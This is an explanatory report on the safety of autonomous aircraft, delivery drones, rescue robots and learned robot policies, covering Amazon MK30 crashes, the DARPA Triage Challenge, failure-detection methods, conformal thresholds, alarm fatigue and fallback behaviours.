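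Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland, with only one recorded real-world activation. One success is almost no evidence of how often the system would fail, so confidence in it still rests mainly on Garmin's flight tests. The small number suggests that Autoland rarely takes over a normal flight and completes an unwanted landing, though the count may omit activations that pilots quickly cancelled.

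### Landing by camera

The Air Current describes Autoland as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs lead to the same actions. It is not a learned policy, and Garmin wanted the system's choice of airport to be explainable. Autoland finds the runway with GPS and stored data, so it can't detect a truck parked there. A camera could fill that gap and back up GPS. Neural networks are most useful in an aircraft for interpreting such images, because engineers can't write rules for how every runway looks in every kind of light.

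In a project completed in 2020, Airbus demonstrated automatic landing by camera on an A350. It made more than 500 flights, about 450 of them only to collect video. Six flights tested automatic flight, each with five take-offs and landings. Even if all 30 landings were perfect, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. The tests showed that the method can work, but 30 landings are far too few to show that it is safe enough for passengers.

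In a simple version of such a system, a neural network marks the runway's edges in the image, and ordinary geometry does the rest:

distance = real runway width ÷ angle that the runway fills in the image

Suppose the runway is 45 metres wide, the aircraft is 3 km away and each pixel covers 0.02 degrees. The runway should then be 43 pixels wide.

| View | Width in the image | Calculated distance |
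|---|---|---|
| Clear | 43 pixels | 3.0 km |
| Haze blurs the edges | 47 pixels | 2.7 km |
| Snow covers a quarter of the width | 32 pixels | 4.0 km |
| Cloud hides the runway | None | None |

Cloud is the easiest to handle, because the system has no estimate and can break off the approach if it has another way to navigate. Haze causes a moderate error that shrinks as the runway grows larger in the image. Snow is more dangerous, because the image may be sharp and the network may find the edges of the cleared strip rather than the runway. The calculated distance then stays a third too long all the way down. On a standard three-degree approach, a system that also measured its height correctly would calculate at 3 km that it was about 50 metres too low. It would then descend too slowly and could touch down too far along the runway.

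More training images of snowy runways could help the network recognise what is in the image. An independent check would help even if the training missed this kind of snow. If GPS gave a distance of 3 km and the camera gave 4 km, the mismatch would reveal the problem, just as comparison with a second angle sensor would have on the 737 MAX. The check is only useful if the two measurements can fail separately, so a camera system that takes its distance from GPS when the image is poor would lose this protection.

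Learned software can also help a pilot without controlling the aircraft, for example by transcribing a controller's instructions or pointing out other aircraft in a camera image. This would be Level 1 in EASA's scheme, and the pilot would have time to reject some mistakes. If the software misses an aircraft, the error is harder for the pilot to notice, because the pilot gets no alert to check and may look outside less often when using the software.

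Some companies want automation to fly the whole trip in normal service. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for the Cessna Caravan, a small utility aeroplane, that would taxi, take off, cruise and land, at first with a pilot on board and later with one on the ground. Because the system is for everyday use, the company can't argue that a crash was likely anyway. It told The Air Current that the system is designed to meet or exceed the safety requirements for small aeroplanes and the existing standards for automatic landing. It is spending much of its time on the pilot's interface, so that the person accountable for the flight can tell what the aircraft is doing and change it.

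## What changes in field operations, where the supervisor is far away?

Field operations are work outside prepared sites, such as delivering parcels by drone, searching a collapsed building or bringing a wounded soldier back from the front. The person responsible may be kilometres away, like the ground-based pilot in Reliable Robotics' plans. They see only what the machine's cameras and radio deliver, which may be late, blurred or missing. They may also have to watch several machines at once.

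### What a one-second delay costs

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres a second when a cable appears in its camera image. The image takes time to reach the supervisor, the supervisor takes time to react, and the command takes time to travel back. If this adds up to one second, the drone covers 15 metres before it even begins to slow down. The full stopping distance is:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

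With braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 37.5 metres to stop. If haze or a poor picture hides the cable until it is 30 metres away, the supervisor can't prevent the collision. Software on the drone that reacts in a tenth of a second could stop it in 24 metres. Without that software, the drone would have to fly at 13 metres per second or less for the supervisor to stop it in time. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone cruises at about 30 metres per second, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). With the same supervisor delay and braking, it would need 120 metres to stop.

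Delay also makes people overcorrect. A supervisor who steers a ground robot using delayed video sees no effect at first, keeps turning and overshoots. Operators can avoid this by waiting for the video to catch up between short movements, but a robot that waits one second for every second it moves takes twice as long to reach a casualty. It therefore makes sense to leave braking and balance to the robot and give the supervisor less urgent decisions, such as where to search next.

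### When the link drops

Radio often fails where responders most need a robot. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) quotes an official at the US Department of Homeland Security on unreliable coverage deep inside buildings. The department tested a remotely operated robot dog and networks in which each radio passes on messages from the others. These networks can carry a signal further indoors, but they can't guarantee a connection.

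A machine therefore needs a plan for losing contact. The supervisor's station normally sends it a regular signal. When the signal stops, the software waits briefly, because most gaps are short, and then starts a behaviour chosen before the mission.

| Behaviour | Usual reason for it | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The link may return, and a stationary machine rarely hits anything | A robot carrying a bleeding casualty stops where no medic can reach it |
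| Return to the start | The radio worked there | A drone flies straight back at a preset height, but a crane has gone up since take-off |
| Land | A drone on the ground can't fall on anyone | The drone is above a river or a busy road |
| Continue the mission | A short gap should not waste the flight | A rescue helicopter arrives, and nobody can tell the drone to leave |

The best choice can change during a single flight. A drone 4 km from its base needs about four and a half minutes to return at 15 metres a second. With six minutes of battery left, it can hold for at most a minute and a half before turning back. If a headwind cuts its ground speed to 10 metres a second, the trip takes almost seven minutes, so the drone has to land somewhere else. In both cases, a drone following a fixed rule to hold for two minutes and then return would run out of battery before reaching its base.

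Amazon's MK30 drone follows a predefined route and normally lands only at its base, according to FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025). But bad weather, an obstacle, other aircraft or several system failures can trigger what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The drone switches to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot. An MK30 did this in Waco in November 2025 after it clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's backyard. It damaged its propellers but hurt nobody. Finding a clear spot would be much harder above a crowded street.

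### Two drones that switched off their motors in the air

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone was landing after a practice delivery at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when its software cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. According to a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal, both drones had false readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and the software registered them as landed. A drone falls 66 metres in about four seconds, so a distant supervisor had almost no chance of preventing either crash.

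According to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication" from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power. Bloomberg described light rain and, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The probable cause doesn't include rain either, so the popular explanation that rain brought the drones down is doubtful.

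Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushes in on landing. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if at least two of these three sensors agreed. At 66 metres neither switch would have been pressed, so a false lidar reading alone would not have confirmed a landing. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. One source suggested that it did so because the new model drops parcels from about 13 feet instead of landing in customers' yards.

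If the source described the voting rule correctly, the old system would have blocked this particular fault, though Amazon called it irresponsible to assume that the system would have prevented an accident. If mud had jammed one of the switches, a single false lidar reading would still have been enough to win the vote.

Stopping the motors too early is much worse than stopping them too late. It destroys the drone and could kill someone underneath, whereas propellers that keep turning for a few seconds after landing waste some battery and could injure someone standing close by. The software should therefore require much stronger evidence to stop the motors than to keep them running. GPS or an air-pressure sensor could have provided a check, because the drones were still tens of metres up.

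Dust had also interfered with altitude readings in Arizona, which Amazon gave as its reason for pausing commercial flights in January 2025. The FAA approved Amazon's changes, including those to altitude sensing, in March 2025. Amazon told Bloomberg that it now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident, but it declined to explain how these work. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a single fault could make several of the inputs wrong at once.

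### A crane that went up after the morning check

In October 2025, two more MK30s crashed within minutes of each other, this time into a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the investigators' records, gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstacles |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
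| 09:49 | The crane operator feels the first drone hit |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the same crane |

The crane operator estimated that the crane reached about 197 feet, and the planned route was at about 200 feet. Amazon's crews normally scanned the area again around midday, so a crane that went up at eight could stand there for four hours before the next scan. The drones also had equipment to detect and avoid obstacles. The FAA noise document, dated a month before the crashes, describes the MK30 as "independently safe". In Tolleson, neither the scan nor the onboard equipment prevented a collision. Nobody was hurt, but a battery caught fire.

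The second crash should have been much easier to prevent than the first. According to the reported times, the second drone stayed at the delivery centre for seven minutes after the first one hit the crane. A rule that stops all departures when one drone disappears would have kept it there, if Amazon's system registered the loss promptly. The published narrative does not include the time when Amazon learned of the first crash. Such a rule might not have helped at Pendleton, because the second drone may already have been in the air, and landing triggered the fault.

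Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and said they would resume the day after that, following an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes suggested a systemic problem. The timeline supports that view, but it doesn't show how often Amazon's drones crash. When FLYING reported on the Waco incident, Amazon had not updated its delivery count since passing 100 in 2023.

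### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers use a simple estimate called fan-out:

number of machines = (time a machine can work unattended ÷ time it then needs from the supervisor) + 1

If a search robot can work for four minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can in theory supervise five. But before helping a robot, the supervisor must work out what it has been doing. If that takes another 30 seconds, the estimate drops to between three and four.

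Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If smoke blinds five robots together and each needs one minute of help, the last one waits four minutes. A casualty with a severed artery could die in that time. The Amazon crashes are a reason not to rely on this assumption, because machines with the same software or the same outdated information about obstacles can fail at almost the same time.

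The estimate can also mislead when a machine is very independent. If a drone needs one minute of help an hour, the formula allows one person to supervise 61 of them. But the formula counts only the help a drone needs when it is working as expected. Nothing would have prompted the drones at Pendleton to signal for help, because their software had registered a normal landing while they were still in the air. A supervisor with 61 drones would need a separate alarm to notice such an error.

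### Robots that look for casualties

The DARPA Triage Challenge provides some of the best public evidence on robots in rescue work. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held three annual events in which drones and ground robots searched for people with simulated injuries. The robots had to estimate things like heart rate, breathing, bleeding and alertness from a distance.

Many systems failed at first. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* reports 2024 results for 11 teams with three runs each, and 13 of the 33 runs scored zero.

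The 2025 event required full autonomy and added smoke, darkness and moving people. These were the scores of four of the nine teams:

| Team | Aircraft crash | Night ambush |
|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 |

DART won the crash course easily but came fourth in the night ambush, while UAS-DTU rose from sixth to second. The courses may have offered different numbers of points, so the rankings are more informative than the totals. Each team has one score per course, so some of the change could be luck, but it is also what you would expect if each system suited some conditions better than others. A responder choosing a robot would need to know how it performs in smoke or at night, and an overall score doesn't show this.

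The scores also don't show how many dangerous injuries the robots missed. Under the rules in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a team gained four points for correctly reporting whether a casualty was bleeding severely and lost two for a wrong answer. Leaving aside bonuses for speed, a robot that guessed at random would average one point per casualty. If a quarter of the casualties were bleeding severely, a robot that always answered "absent" would average 2.5 points while missing every severe bleed.

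The robots also can't see some wounds. A medic often rolls a casualty over to check the back for blood, but the robots don't do this, as a speaker explains in Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*. Medics now examine all casualties by hand in the first stage of triage, but DARPA (2026) expects them to examine only priority casualties by hand once robots do the first assessment. This would save time when medics are scarce, but someone with a hidden back wound could wait longer than today if a robot rated the injury as minor.

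In the November 2026 finals of the DARPA Triage Challenge, robots worked alongside medics. Teams first had to pass tests in which their robots found and assessed casualties fully autonomously, and false alarms lowered their scores. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the final scenario, a tornado at an open-air market with 54 casualties, some trapped in basements and collapsed buildings. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won with custom-built drones and three Spot robot dogs.

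DART won the separate tests for finding casualties, rapid triage and assessing injuries, but finished second when the robots worked with medics. RoboScout won only the test for vital signs. This suggests that the robots that are best at individual tasks are not always the most useful to medics, although DARPA's list of winners doesn't include scores and the margins may have been small.

RoboScout's victory also does not prove that its robots could work alone throughout. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, a team earned 15 bonus points if its robots operated autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario, so people could control them up to 40% of the time without losing the bonus.

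### Carrying the wounded

Robots already help evacuate wounded people, but mostly under remote control. Ukrainian units have used remotely driven ground vehicles to bring wounded soldiers back from the front. A successful trip is good evidence that the vehicle can carry a person over rough ground and that the radio link held, but not that the vehicle could choose a route by itself, which it would need to do if jamming cut the link halfway.

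Autonomous evacuation is still a research goal. In May 2026, DARPA began looking for "medicbots" that could link up to drag wounded people to safety, inject drugs and form splints around broken limbs, according to *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (Peck, 2026).

A robot that drags a casualty has a distant supervisor and, like a care robot, handles a frail body. If the casualty's arm catches on debris while the robot moves at one metre a second, and the supervisor's control is delayed by one second, the robot will pull on the arm for another metre. A force sensor on the robot could stop it within a few centimetres, but under fire or next to a spreading blaze, stopping may do the casualty more harm than an injured arm.

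## How can a machine tell that it is failing?

A force sensor can stop a rescue robot when a casualty's arm catches on debris, because engineers can decide in advance how much force is too much. But many failures of learned policies do not exceed any preset limit. A robot may move smoothly and with ordinary force while reaching for the wrong cup or losing its grip on a needle. To catch these failures, engineers add a failure detector, which estimates during a task whether the machine is failing or about to fail.

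Most failure detectors calculate a score several times a second and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. They can miss a failure or give a false alarm, which is a warning during a run that would have succeeded. Detectors differ mainly in what they measure.

### Disagreement between predictions

When several versions of a policy plan different movements from the same camera image, their disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. But training several large vision-language-action models is expensive. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead make small random changes to the weights of a single model. They run the original and four altered copies on each image and calculate:

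score = variance between the five plans, averaged over every planned step and every direction of movement

They then average the last five scores, so that one odd plan doesn't trigger an alarm. Only the original model's plan reaches the motors.

In a test on a real robot, researchers trained an arm to put a green cup in a box and then gave it a black one. Over 30 successful and 20 failed runs, a detector based on disagreement reached an AUROC of 0.862. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. A simpler detector, which measured only how unfamiliar the policy's internal state was, reached 0.948. But in 6,000 simulated runs with many kinds of change, disagreement did better, averaging 0.866 compared with 0.736 for unfamiliarity.

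The method needs no extra training, but it needs some recorded failures. Lee and Har chose the size of the random changes using 30 other runs, ten of which had failed. Tripling that size lowered the AUROC on those runs from 0.75 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

Another approach, which needs less computation, compares a policy's new plan with its previous one. Many policies plan a series of movements, carry out only the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the new plan departs from the old one in the overlap, relative to the robot's speed, because a change of 5 mm matters more while the robot slowly inserts a peg than while it swings its arm across a table. Together with a second measure, this check added only 1% to 2% to the computing time. Methods that sampled 32 plans at every step were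 too slow to run live.

None of these methods can catch a policy that is consistently wrong. Seligmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions. In one of Lee and Har's simulated tests, with objects in new places, the policy succeeded only 21% of the time. Repeated samples from the unaltered policy gave an AUROC of 0.484, no better than guessing, and the altered copies reached only 0.640.

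### Distance from the training data

A detector can also measure how unusual the current situation is. Seligmann and colleagues record the numbers that the policy's network produces just before its output, and compare them with the same numbers across the training data. For a single number, the calculation is:

distance = (current value − training average) ÷ training standard deviation

If a number averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations above the average. The Mahalanobis distance extends this measure to thousands of numbers and accounts for those that normally rise and fall together.

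But a robot may fold a new duvet without difficulty, then drop a familiar cup in a familiar kitchen, so detecting an unfamiliar situation is not the same as detecting a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a Mahalanobis detector for one simulated policy had a balanced accuracy of 67.0% on the kinds of task it was built for, but 51.3% on new ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%.

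Detecting unfamiliarity probably worked so well with the black cup because the robot had one task and the researchers changed one thing, so anything unusual was likely to mean trouble. In a home, where something is new every day, the same detector would flag far more harmless surprises.

### Patterns inside the policy's network

If engineers have recordings of failures, they can train a small second network to recognise the activity inside the main network that accompanies them. But people usually record only that a run failed, not when. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, labelling the whole run as a failure trains the detector to treat the correct grasp as a sign of failure.

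Park and colleagues avoid this by training the detector so that its highest score in a failed run exceeds its highest score in a successful one, whenever those scores occur. They also train it to keep scores high after their sharpest rise. On a real robot arm, the detector reached balanced accuracies of 91% and 97% on two sets of tasks that were not in its training data.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a similar detector only on the moments before each failure. The detector takes about a tenth of a millisecond per step and also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help the robot choose a correction.

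In one study of robot failure detection, a failure counted as caught only if the alarm came no later than the failure itself. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%, the study's detector caught between 39% and 48% of failures in time on new simulated tasks. On a new task with a real robot, it caught 25.8%. This was barely better than the 20% that a detector would catch by flagging runs at random from their first moment, although it was the best result of any method tested on that robot.

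The two studies used different robots and tasks, but the large gap between their results is probably because Park and colleagues' balanced accuracy gives credit for an alarm at any point in a failed run. Recognising a failure that has already happened is much easier than predicting one. A late alarm is still useful if the robot has dropped a carrot, but it can't prevent an injury such as a cut artery.

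### Lack of progress

A robot can also fail without behaving erratically, for example by stalling or by smoothly putting an object in the wrong place. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) treats this as a separate problem. One monitor adds up the inconsistencies between successive plans, while a vision-language model uses the video so far and a description of the task to assess whether the robot is making progress. Together they detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks.

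A progress check is slow because the robot has to run for a while before a lack of progress shows. Agia argues that this is acceptable because a stalled robot, unlike an erratic one, does not need immediate attention. That is reasonable if the robot is closing a box, but not if it is holding a frail person.

### A forecast of what the camera should show

A world model is a network that learns how a scene normally changes when the robot moves. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained one on successful demonstrations of four surgical exercises, two simulated and two on a research version of the da Vinci robot. The model receives four recent camera images and the next four movement commands. After the robot completes those movements, the detector calculates how improbable the new image is, given what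 normally follows such commands.

The researchers tested it on 320 failed and 80 successful runs. With a camera mounted near the instrument's tip, it detected 95.6% of the failures and gave false alarms in 2.5% of the successful runs. The alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began, on average. They ran other detectors on the same failures:

| Failure | World model | Unfamiliar image | Disagreement among three policies | Vision-language model |
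|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Needle slips in the grip | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Blood on the lens (needle task) | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Stray needle enters the scene | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Camera image freezes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All 320 failures | 95.6% | 42.2% | 32.2% | 17.8% |
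| False alarms in 80 successful runs | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 16.2% |

A forecast helps detect the slipping needle. Each image looks normal by itself, and the policies agree on what to do next, but the needle isn't where the last movement should have put it.

This method's weakness is that it depends on the camera's view. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the world model detected only 46.2% of failures and missed all 40 insecure grasps in the two simulated tasks. The better result depends on a camera close to the tissue, where real blood could damage it. The researchers also staged 230 of the 320 failures. The detector caught 98.7% of the staged failures but 87.8% of those the policy produced by itself, and the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use.

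### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model could in principle detect a failure that doesn't show in the robot's movements, such as giving a pill to the wrong patient. It needs only a video and a description of the task, so the same model could work for any robot.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recordings of finished attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it misjudged about one attempt in four. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

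The models judged success well when it depended on which object had moved and badly when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, no model scored above 0.60. A care robot would face the same difficulty in judging whether a sling is fastened. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models also tended to call an attempt a success, which is the more dangerous error for a safety monitor.

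More reasoning did not help, since wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Cropping the video to the part of the scene that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 percentage points, which suggests that some errors come from details too small to make out in the full frame.

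A live monitor must also be fast. Park and colleagues compared a vision-language model with their own detector. The model took 2.3 seconds per judgment, while the detector took a thousandth of a second. The model was also less accurate, at 71% against 84%. A 2.3-second delay is short enough for checking whether a tray has reached the right bed, but too long for stopping a moving scalpel.

### Where to set the threshold

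A score is useless without a threshold, and engineers can't choose one by intuition because the numbers have no natural meaning. Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold from past runs so that a chosen error rate holds on average if new runs resemble the old ones. It works in three steps:

1. Record n successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose a, the false-alarm rate that is tolerable.
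3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest, and use as the threshold the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up.

With 19 successful runs and a tolerable rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If the next successful run resembles the other 19, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a 2 in 20 chance, or 10%.

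Huang and colleagues also used 19 runs but tolerated a false-alarm rate of only 5%, so their threshold was the highest of the 19 scores. They could not have set a lower rate with 19 runs, because the formula would have required a 20th score. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 successful runs, which may be hard to collect for a new operation.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many sets of calibration runs. By chance, a team may record 19 unusually smooth runs and set the threshold too low. With 19 runs and a target of 10%, about one team in twelve would have an actual false-alarm rate above 20%.

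The method limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the threshold is calculated only from successful runs. If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, the threshold would still keep false alarms to 10%, but the detector would catch only 10% of failures. A manufacturer could therefore advertise a conformal guarantee for a detector that misses 90% of failures.

Podolinsky and colleagues address this by calibrating on failed runs as well. Their procedure looks for a threshold that keeps false alarms within a limit and catches a minimum share of failures in time. If it finds none, it returns no threshold, so developers learn before deployment that the detector isn't good enough. The procedure returned no threshold in four to seven of their 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target.

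Neither approach covers conditions that differ from the calibration runs. A patient with scarred tissue or a home with dim lighting can raise the scores of good runs, and the 10% limit then no longer applies. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested new tasks, ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target in at most 21% of experiments. Their own thresholds met it in 40% to 86% of the experiments where the procedure returned a threshold. That is much better, but a hospital could not rely on it for each new patient.

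### A catheter study in full

*Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a detector can perform almost perfectly in simulation and then become unreliable on a physical robot. Doctors can deliver a brain implant without opening the skull by threading it through veins from the neck into the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain. The researchers wanted a robot to steer the guidewire and catheter there by itself.

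They divided the route into two stages, from the neck to the start of the sinus and then along the sinus. They trained a policy for each stage by trial and error in simulation. The simulation used a model of one set of veins, which the software randomly stretched, bent and widened. Each policy received the current and previous positions of three points near the guidewire's tip, the target and the last movement, but not the X-ray image or the shape of the veins.

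The researchers then trained a separate failure predictor for each stage on successful and failed simulated runs. Each predictor used the policy's input, the change since the previous step and the progress of the run to estimate the probability of failure within the next 20 control steps, or about 2.7 seconds. A probability of 50% triggered a warning on the screen.

The policy was tested in two sets of veins, one of which it had never encountered. It made 250 simulated attempts at each stage in each set. The real robot also ran each stage five times in printed plastic models of both sets, with X-ray used to track the guidewire.

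| Veins and stage | Simulated runs that succeeded | Failures detected | False alarms | Physical runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training veins, neck to sinus | 85.6% | 36 of 36 | 2.3% | 4 of 5 |
| Training veins, along the sinus | 98.4% | 4 of 4 | 0.8% | 4 of 5 |
| New veins, neck to sinus | 42.0% | 144 of 145 | 6.7% | 2 of 5 |
| New veins, along the sinus | 91.6% | 21 of 21 | 0.9% | 4 of 5 |

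In simulation, the predictors detected 99.3% to 100% of failures, typically about three seconds ahead. Encouragingly, they did so even in the new veins, where the policy struggled on the first stage and a detector is therefore most useful.

In the plastic veins, the predicted risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs. On the route from the neck, the average risk stayed above 50% for much of the later part of successful runs, and along the sinus it climbed to between 40% and 60%. A surgeon watching the screen would often have seen a warning while the robot was doing well.

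Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the tracked movements, the timing or the image coordinates differed between the simulator and the real robot. The phase predictor in the rabbit study failed similarly when the camera changed. Friction caused most of the failures in the plastic veins, often by trapping the guidewire in a side branch, and the simulator may also have reproduced that friction poorly.

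The time limit may have contributed too. A simulated run had about 60 seconds to reach the target, and successful runs took only 10 to 13 seconds on average, so a run still going after 55 seconds was almost certain to fail. If the progress input reflected elapsed time, the predictor could have learned to predict failure partly from how long a run had lasted. Successful physical runs would then have resembled simulated failures, because they used a much larger share of their five-minute limit, on average between 28% and 63%.

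This would also make the three seconds' warning less valuable. In the new veins, failed simulated runs from the neck covered only about 8% of the route. The guidewire had probably been stuck for most of the minute, so the warning may have come three seconds before time ran out, well after the guidewire got stuck.

The physical test was small, and the researchers present the predictor as a demonstration rather than a validated safety system. They recommend recalibrating it on physical runs and setting separate thresholds for each stage.

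### When most warnings are false

In the simulated runs from the neck through the new veins, 144 of the 151 warnings were right. But 58% of those runs failed, and no hospital would use a robot that fails that often. The share of warnings that are right depends heavily on how common failure is:

share of warnings that are right = (f × d) ÷ (f × d + (1 − f) × a)

Suppose a machine fails on 2% of its runs, and a detector catches 99% of those failures but also raises a false alarm on 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, 20 fail, and the detector catches nearly all of them. It also raises 49 false alarms on the 980 successful runs. Only about 20 of the 69 warnings, or 29%, are correct.

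Catching every failure would barely change this figure, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 67%. If the policy improved until it failed only once in 1,000 runs and the detector stayed the same, the figure would fall to about 2%. A safer robot would therefore need a better detector to keep its warnings as believable.

At these rates, a carer whose robot does 50 tasks a day would deal with about one real failure and two or three false alarms daily. People who learn that most alarms are false tend to respond slowly or silence them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Some insulin-pump users gave up automatic mode partly because of its demands, and care-home staff may switch off a device whose alerts add to their work. Robertshaw and colleagues warn that alarms during successful runs could increase the operator's workload.

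False alarms do little harm if the response is mild. If the robot pauses for five seconds to take another image, 49 false alarms add about four minutes over 1,000 runs, and nobody has to do anything. This example has about two and a half false alarms for each real one, so a response that prevents the failure is worthwhile if the failure is more than two and a half times as harmful as a needless response. Almost any injury would meet that test.

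Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated this kind of response with a robot that was about to miss a toy mushroom. The alarm paused the policy, a correction moved the gripper towards the mushroom, and the policy resumed and grasped it. Designers can reserve stronger responses for stronger evidence. The catheter system showed a warning at 50% risk but withdrew the guidewire only after the risk stayed above 80% for six steps in a row.

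However, the reply works only where a mild response exists. Even briefly withdrawing a guidewire can prolong the procedure and scrape the vessel wall, and Robertshaw and colleagues did not run a comparison without the withdrawal. Repeated small interruptions could also cause a run that was going well to fail.

Requiring two detectors to agree is another way to reduce false alarms, but it can cause many more failures to be missed. When Huang and colleagues required alarms from both the instrument camera and the fixed camera, the false alarm rate fell from 2.5% to zero, but the detection rate fell from 95.6% to 45.6%.

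### When the monitor shares the policy's error

If a feeding robot's depth camera develops a fault and places everything two centimetres too far away, the policy will push the spoon two centimetres too far into the mouth. Altered copies of the policy will produce matching movements, because they all receive the same wrong distance. The scene looks familiar, the spoon appears to be making normal progress, and a vision-language model that receives the same camera's images may not detect the error. The false angle-of-attack reading in the 737 MAX would likewise have misled any monitor that relied on the same sensor.

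The frozen camera in Huang and colleagues' test is a milder case. The detectors based on unfamiliar images, on disagreement and on a vision-language model caught none of the ten failures, because the frozen picture still showed a normal scene. The world model caught nine because it also received the robot's commands, which meant that the picture should have changed. When the researchers removed the commands, it caught only two. They note that a simple dedicated check may be enough for a fault like this.

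A policy and its failure detector can also make the same error if they are trained on the same recordings. If no recording includes a patient whose artery crosses the bile duct, the policy may mistake the artery for the duct, and the detector may give that mistake a low failure score.

Even if only a few failures come from errors that the robot and its detector share, they can outnumber all the others that a good detector misses. Suppose a feeding robot fails in 200 of 10,000 runs, and its detector catches 99% of the failures and misses two. If a tenth of the failures come from shared errors, the detector misses all 20 of those and about two of the other 180. Improving the detector from 99% to 99.9% on those 180 would catch fewer than two of the 22 missed failures. To catch the other 20, the robot needs a sensor that can fail separately from its camera, such as a force sensor on the spoon.

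## What can the machine do when stopping is not safe?

A force sensor on a feeding robot's spoon can reveal that the camera has misjudged the distance to the mouth, but the robot still needs a safe next movement. Engineers use the term "fallback" for what a machine does when it can no longer rely on its normal policy. A factory arm can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight or a robot holding a person above the floor needs other options.

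### From slowing down to an emergency manoeuvre

The table lists the main fallbacks, roughly from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Fallback | When it helps | When it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Glare hides a person's mouth, and a slower spoon gives the camera time to take more images | An aeroplane is already close to its stall speed |
| Hold still | A bone-milling robot loses track of the leg and stops its cutter | A rigidly held needle is in the liver, which moves as the patient breathes |
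| Retreat | A person coughs as the spoon approaches | The gripper is still closed on tissue and tears it on the way out |
| Try again | A gripper misses a cup on a table | A needle misses a vein, and each new attempt makes another hole |
| Ask a person | Two patients' medicine cups look alike | Someone is slipping out of the robot's arms, and nobody can answer within a second |
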